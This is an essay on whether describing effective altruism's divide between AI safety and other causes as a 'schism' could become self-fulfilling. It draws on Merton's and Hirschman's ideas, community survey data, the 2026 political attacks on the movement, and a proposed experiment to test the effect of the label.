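The commenter who told Phib that "schism" might become a self-fulfilling prophecy thought this was unlikely but would be very harmful. An unlikely harm can still be a good reason to choose another word. If "schism" had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a break that lost the movement $10 million worth of good, the expected loss from using it would be $10,000. A writer could avoid that loss by using "disagreement" instead, assuming that avoiding "schism" has no downsides.

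### How a false belief comes true

The American sociologist Robert Merton described the mechanism in a 1948 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. His best-known example is a run on a bank. Even a sound bank lends out most of its deposits, so it cannot repay everybody on the same day. If a rumour spreads that it is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails, which they take as proof that they were right. Merton used the term only for beliefs that are false at first and come true because people act on them.

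Another of his examples is closer to a quarrel inside a movement. Many white trade unionists in the United States believed that Black workers were strikebreakers and kept them out of the unions. Excluded workers who were short of work then had good reason to take strikers' jobs, and the unionists saw this as proof that they had been right.

In effective altruism the steps might be:

1. A malaria researcher hears that the movement has divided into AI people and everyone else.
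2. She expects to feel out of place at the next conference and to meet few colleagues there.
3. She stays at home, or goes but says less.
4. Colleagues who came partly to see her have less reason to come again.
5. The conference becomes more uniform, and the next malaria researcher who hears about the division can see it for herself.

Talk of a split can lower attendance at a conference because people decide whether to go partly by guessing who else will. Suppose 120 people in global health are thinking of attending. Thirty will go whatever happens, another 30 want at least 50 colleagues there, and the other 60 want at least 100. If they all expect 120, all 120 go. If talk of a split makes them expect only 80, the last 60 stay at home and 60 turn up. The next year everyone expects 60, so 60 come again, and attendance stays at that level even if everyone has forgotten the talk of a split.

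Merton did not think such cycles were inevitable. He pointed out that US bank failures fell sharply after the government insured deposits and reformed banking. Conference organisers can offer similar but weaker reassurance by telling people who else is coming. Laing wrote in the replies to Barnes that he applied for his first EA Global only after the organisers had estimated how many attendees would focus on global health.

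### Who can leave most easily

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a worsening organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Voice can weaken when exit is easy. When Nigeria's railways gave poor service, the customers who would have complained loudest sent their goods by lorry instead, and service stayed poor.

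Global health workers have many alternatives to effective altruism. Effective altruists supplied well under 1 per cent of international health aid in 2021. In the replies to Barnes, David Nash pointed out that the health aid total leaves out more than $100 billion of other development aid and probably over a trillion dollars that poorer countries spend on their own development and welfare. A malaria specialist who is disappointed by an EA conference can attend one on tropical medicine instead, without changing her job or her friends. The forum user lilly, who had met uneasy global health attendees at EA conferences, feared that a growing focus on AI would push such people out because they have these alternatives.

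If they leave, the people who remain will hear fewer objections to putting AI first. Hirschman thought loyalty could slow such departures by keeping people around long enough to complain. Staying also gives them time to change their minds. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the New York conference in October, told AFP that he had found the rise of AI as a cause "a little bit off-putting" at first, and later decided he had been "totally wrong". If he had left when he first had doubts, he might never have heard the arguments that persuaded him, and supporters of AI safety would not have heard his doubts.

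AI safety workers, too, can now easily leave the effective altruism community, since their field has its own courses and employers. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) thinks AI safety is becoming a separate movement in practice.

### What people have reported

One participant in the 2023 discussion, Vaipan, described a cycle much like Merton's. Someone who sees a forum full of posts about AI concludes that effective altruism is now about AI and that they do not belong. Funding gives the same impression. A person who cannot find a job in another cause may switch to AI "out of necessity instead of conviction". If CEA appears to value career changes into AI above others, local organisers will look for people who might move into AI. Vaipan expected the community to become more male and more technical as a result.

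These reports do not separate the effect of a label from the effect of real changes in funding and content. Vaipan's newcomer was reacting to posts and grants, and would have seen the same posts even if nobody had written "schism". A malaria researcher who decides that a conference has less to offer her than it used to may be right. If she is right and leaves, the conference loses her because it changed, not because people called the disagreement a split.

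lilly proposed checking whether people in global health were attending fewer EA Globals, having worse experiences there or returning less often than others. CEA could probably answer some of this from its own records. The answers would show whether people were leaving but not whether a word had driven them away.

The best survey of withdrawal comes from Rethink Priorities. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on community health survey results*, asked 398 people in the winter of 2023–24 how their involvement had changed. Thirty-nine per cent were less engaged than a year earlier and 29 per cent were more engaged. Some reported specific changes:

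| Change | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stopped saying "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas | 31% |
| Temporarily stopped promoting EA | 15% |
| Stopped using online EA spaces | 6.8% |
| Permanently stopped promoting EA projects or ideas | 6.3% |
| Stopped attending EA events | 5.5% |
| Stopped donating to EA causes | 2.5% |

Far more people had stopped using the name than had stopped the activities. But people who had left completely were unlikely to fill in the survey, so the true number who left is probably higher. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers did not establish whether the people who complained about too much focus on AI were the ones who withdrew. Moss suggested waiting for a larger sample to test which complaints predicted which changes.

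*EA Survey 2022* found that people who ranked longtermist causes above near-term ones were already more satisfied with the community than others. Phib's post came out the following year, so it cannot have caused that gap, though people had complained about the growing focus on AI before then. Average satisfaction among survey respondents fell only slightly, from 7.16 out of 10 in 2022 to 7.11 in 2024. If talk of a split did harm in those years, it did not noticeably lower the satisfaction of those who stayed.

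There is better evidence that one departure leads to another. In the 2019 EA Survey, 43 per cent of respondents said personal contacts were important in keeping them involved, the most common answer. About a quarter knew somebody who had dropped out. In explaining why that person left, 30 per cent of this group mentioned bad experiences with other effective altruists, and 25 per cent mentioned a lack of friends or a community interested in effective altruism. These accounts are second-hand, but they suggest that losing a few well-liked people could lead several others to leave.

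### The case for naming the division

A rumour that a bank is bankrupt harms depositors if the bank is sound. If the rumour is true, starting it helps the other depositors, because silence benefits only those who withdraw their money first.

The same is true of a student choosing between introductory courses. If a course on doing the most good mostly leads people into AI safety, a student who hopes to work on malaria should know that before she spends eight weeks on it. Most of the funders and leaders in the 2023 working group thought the movement's outreach understated its concern with existential risk. Asking members to avoid divisive words would make that problem worse, mainly for newcomers, who know the least about where the movement's money and jobs are.

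People also have to name a division before they can negotiate over it. Suppose a student group spends $8,000 of its $10,000 budget on AI events, and the organisers describe them all as "effective altruism". Members who care about animals may feel vaguely unwelcome and drift away. If one of them says the group has an AI wing and a wing for everyone else, the members can argue about whether the second wing should get $4,000 or would do better as a separate society. Hirschman's "voice" requires somebody to say what has gone wrong, even if that makes the meeting awkward.

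Vaipan did not want to look back in five years and find that the community's variety of interests had "just disappeared". If people avoid talking about such a loss for fear of causing it, they may not notice that it has already happened.

Plain facts can also put people off. A malaria researcher may find "one attendee in ten works on global health" more discouraging than "schism", because she can't dispute a headcount the way she can dispute a label. Banning the word would therefore do little to protect the community. A better way to prevent a run of departures is to tell people what they can still expect, as the organisers did for Laing.

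### Outsiders who see one movement

In September 2026 American officials made the opposite claim, that effective altruism and AI safety were the same thing. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about superintelligence, and Dario Amodei and other heads of AI companies called for slower development. The Defense Department responded on X with "Americanism, not effective altruism". According to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described organisations linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

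The officials had a political reason to merge the two. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the attacks as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. It is easier to attack an unfamiliar philosophy once championed by a convicted fraudster than a worry that much of the public shares. The tactic does not seem to have worked so far. In a recent Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

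Writers outside the government used the label just as freely:

- Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, blamed effective altruists for a premeditated campaign to win public support for a slowdown.
- Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* attached the name to Irreplaceable, a protest group with veterans of the climate movement among its founders. The connection ran through a strategist who also worked for the Center for AI Safety, which has had EA funding. Irreplaceable had not disclosed its donors.
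- Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization".
- Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, renamed the rationalist community "the EA formation", although some prominent rationalists have lost interest in effective altruism.

A report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color shows how easily people can confuse effective altruism with AI safety. According to the report, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, compared effective altruism with Marxism. But the remarks it quotes attack obsession with AI safety and do not mention effective altruism.

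Even a careful attempt to separate effective altruists from "safetyists" was inconsistent. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* lists them as different factions, saying that effective altruists provide the money while safetyists do the research and campaigning. But it puts Yudkowsky, who has spent two decades on research and campaigning, among the effective altruists.

The label is partly true, because effective altruists funded and staffed much of the early AI safety field. Zachary Robinson of CEA denied that effective altruism and AI safety are the same, but acknowledged that AI safety gets the most emphasis today. Olvera listed what the label leaves out, including campaigns to remove lead from paint, money for a malaria vaccine trial and early support for Americans who wanted cities to allow more housing.

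Outsiders who keep describing effective altruism as an AI movement could still make that description more accurate by changing who joins. Suppose 100 students a year would normally join local EA groups, half of them for AI and half for other causes. If headlines about an AI movement put off 20 of those interested in other causes and attract 10 more who are worried about AI, the groups gain 60 people for AI and 30 for other causes. AI's share of newcomers rises from half to two-thirds, although no group has changed its programme.

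### Avoiding the name

Some of the best-known people in AI reject the label "effective altruist". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes both and reports that Dario Amodei has insisted he is not a member.

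Critics point to the ties between Anthropic's leaders and effective altruism. Dario Amodei was once Karnofsky's roommate, according to The Standard, and Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. These connections show where some of the company's people and ideas came from, but not that its leaders accept cause neutrality or agree with the movement's priorities today. The leaders also have a commercial reason to distance themselves from the movement, since a political fight over it could worry investors as Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public.

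People had begun avoiding the name well before the attacks of 2026. Many of the 31 per cent who had stopped saying "EA" by the winter of 2023–24 probably did so because of the collapse of FTX. Moss suggested that someone could remain fully committed but think it unwise to promote the movement during a scandal. Unlike the other changes in the survey, dropping the name was fairly common among satisfied people too.

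A malaria charity loses little by describing its work without mentioning effective altruism, but the movement as a whole would find this harder to do. Moss noted that people who promote "high impact careers" or "existential security" separately give up a single established brand. A donor might then support one project for years without learning that other causes exist. The term "AI safety" may have the same problem, since Olvera reports that many people who work on computer chips, cybersecurity or the faults of AI models would rather not use it for themselves either.

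### Does an attack unite the groups?

The September attacks gave people in every cause something to resent. A memo by a Trump political adviser that circulated in the White House accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The three phrases target global health, animal welfare and longtermism. Robinson told AFP that he saw the attention as a chance to explain the movement, because "people are curious to learn about us now".

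But each group could also protect itself by leaving the others. Someone lobbying Republicans for AI safety laws would find it easier without any connection to shrimp or Sam Bankman-Fried. A malaria charity that wants help from the American government would do better without a reputation for predicting doom. In a simple model with invented numbers, the attacks cost each group some public support:

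| | Global health keeps the name | Global health drops the name |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety keeps the name | Each loses 2 points | AI safety loses 5, global health loses 1 |
| AI safety drops the name | AI safety loses 1, global health loses 5 | Each loses 3 points |

Each group loses less by dropping the name, whatever the other group does. But if both drop it, each loses 3 points instead of the 2 they would have lost by both keeping it. Groups that trust each other, or expect to need each other later, are more likely to avoid this. Rainbow Movement, the Czech environmental group, split under similar pressure.

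It is too early to tell which way effective altruists will go. Robinson was encouraged by attendance at the New York conference, but Olvera thought much of the movement was keeping quiet. She defended the movement partly by dividing AI safety in a new way, into a "loud minority" who think AI will more likely than not kill everyone and a majority with narrower worries. That division may be accurate, but someone in the minority could reasonably feel that an ally had abandoned them to the critics.

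### How to test for a labelling effect

An experiment would have to vary the label while keeping the facts the same. CEA could invite people interested in global health to one of two real conferences, one devoting 10 per cent of its sessions to global health and the other 25 per cent. Half of the invitations to each event, chosen at random, would truthfully mention that some members see a "schism" between AI safety and other causes. The rest would mention, also truthfully, that some members see a "division of labour".

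The percentages below are invented results, showing how many people might apply:

| Wording of the invitation | 10% of sessions on global health | 25% of sessions on global health |
|---|---|---|
| "Schism" | 26% | 44% |
| "Division of labour" | 38% | 56% |

Here the word "schism" lowers applications by 12 percentage points at both events. Applications are 18 points lower at the event with less global health content, though its date or location could explain some of that difference. The invitation should also ask people how welcome they would feel and how many colleagues they expect to meet. If the word works in the way Merton described, people who read it should expect to feel less welcome and to meet fewer colleagues, and they should also be less likely to apply.

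The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, with *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the shares who apply under each wording:

*people needed per wording ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

About 555 people gave global health the highest rating in the 2024 EA Survey. An experiment that divided them into two equal groups could detect a fall in the share who apply from 50 per cent to about 38 per cent. Detecting a fall to 45 per cent would take more than 3,000 people, so a null result from 555 could not rule out a modest effect.

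The attacks of September 2026 allow a rougher test. Local groups in the United States probably saw far more of the coverage than groups elsewhere. If sign-ups from people interested in global health fell by 15 per cent in American groups and 5 per cent in the others, the coverage might explain the extra 10 percentage points, provided sign-ups had followed similar trends beforehand and nothing else made them diverge.

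Either test could show a cycle only if the researchers followed people for longer than one event. They could send everyone in the experiment the same neutral invitation a year later. If those who had first read "schism" still applied less often, the word would have had a lasting effect on them. To find out whether their absence also kept colleagues away, researchers would need to assign one wording to each local group and compare how many people were still attending a year later.
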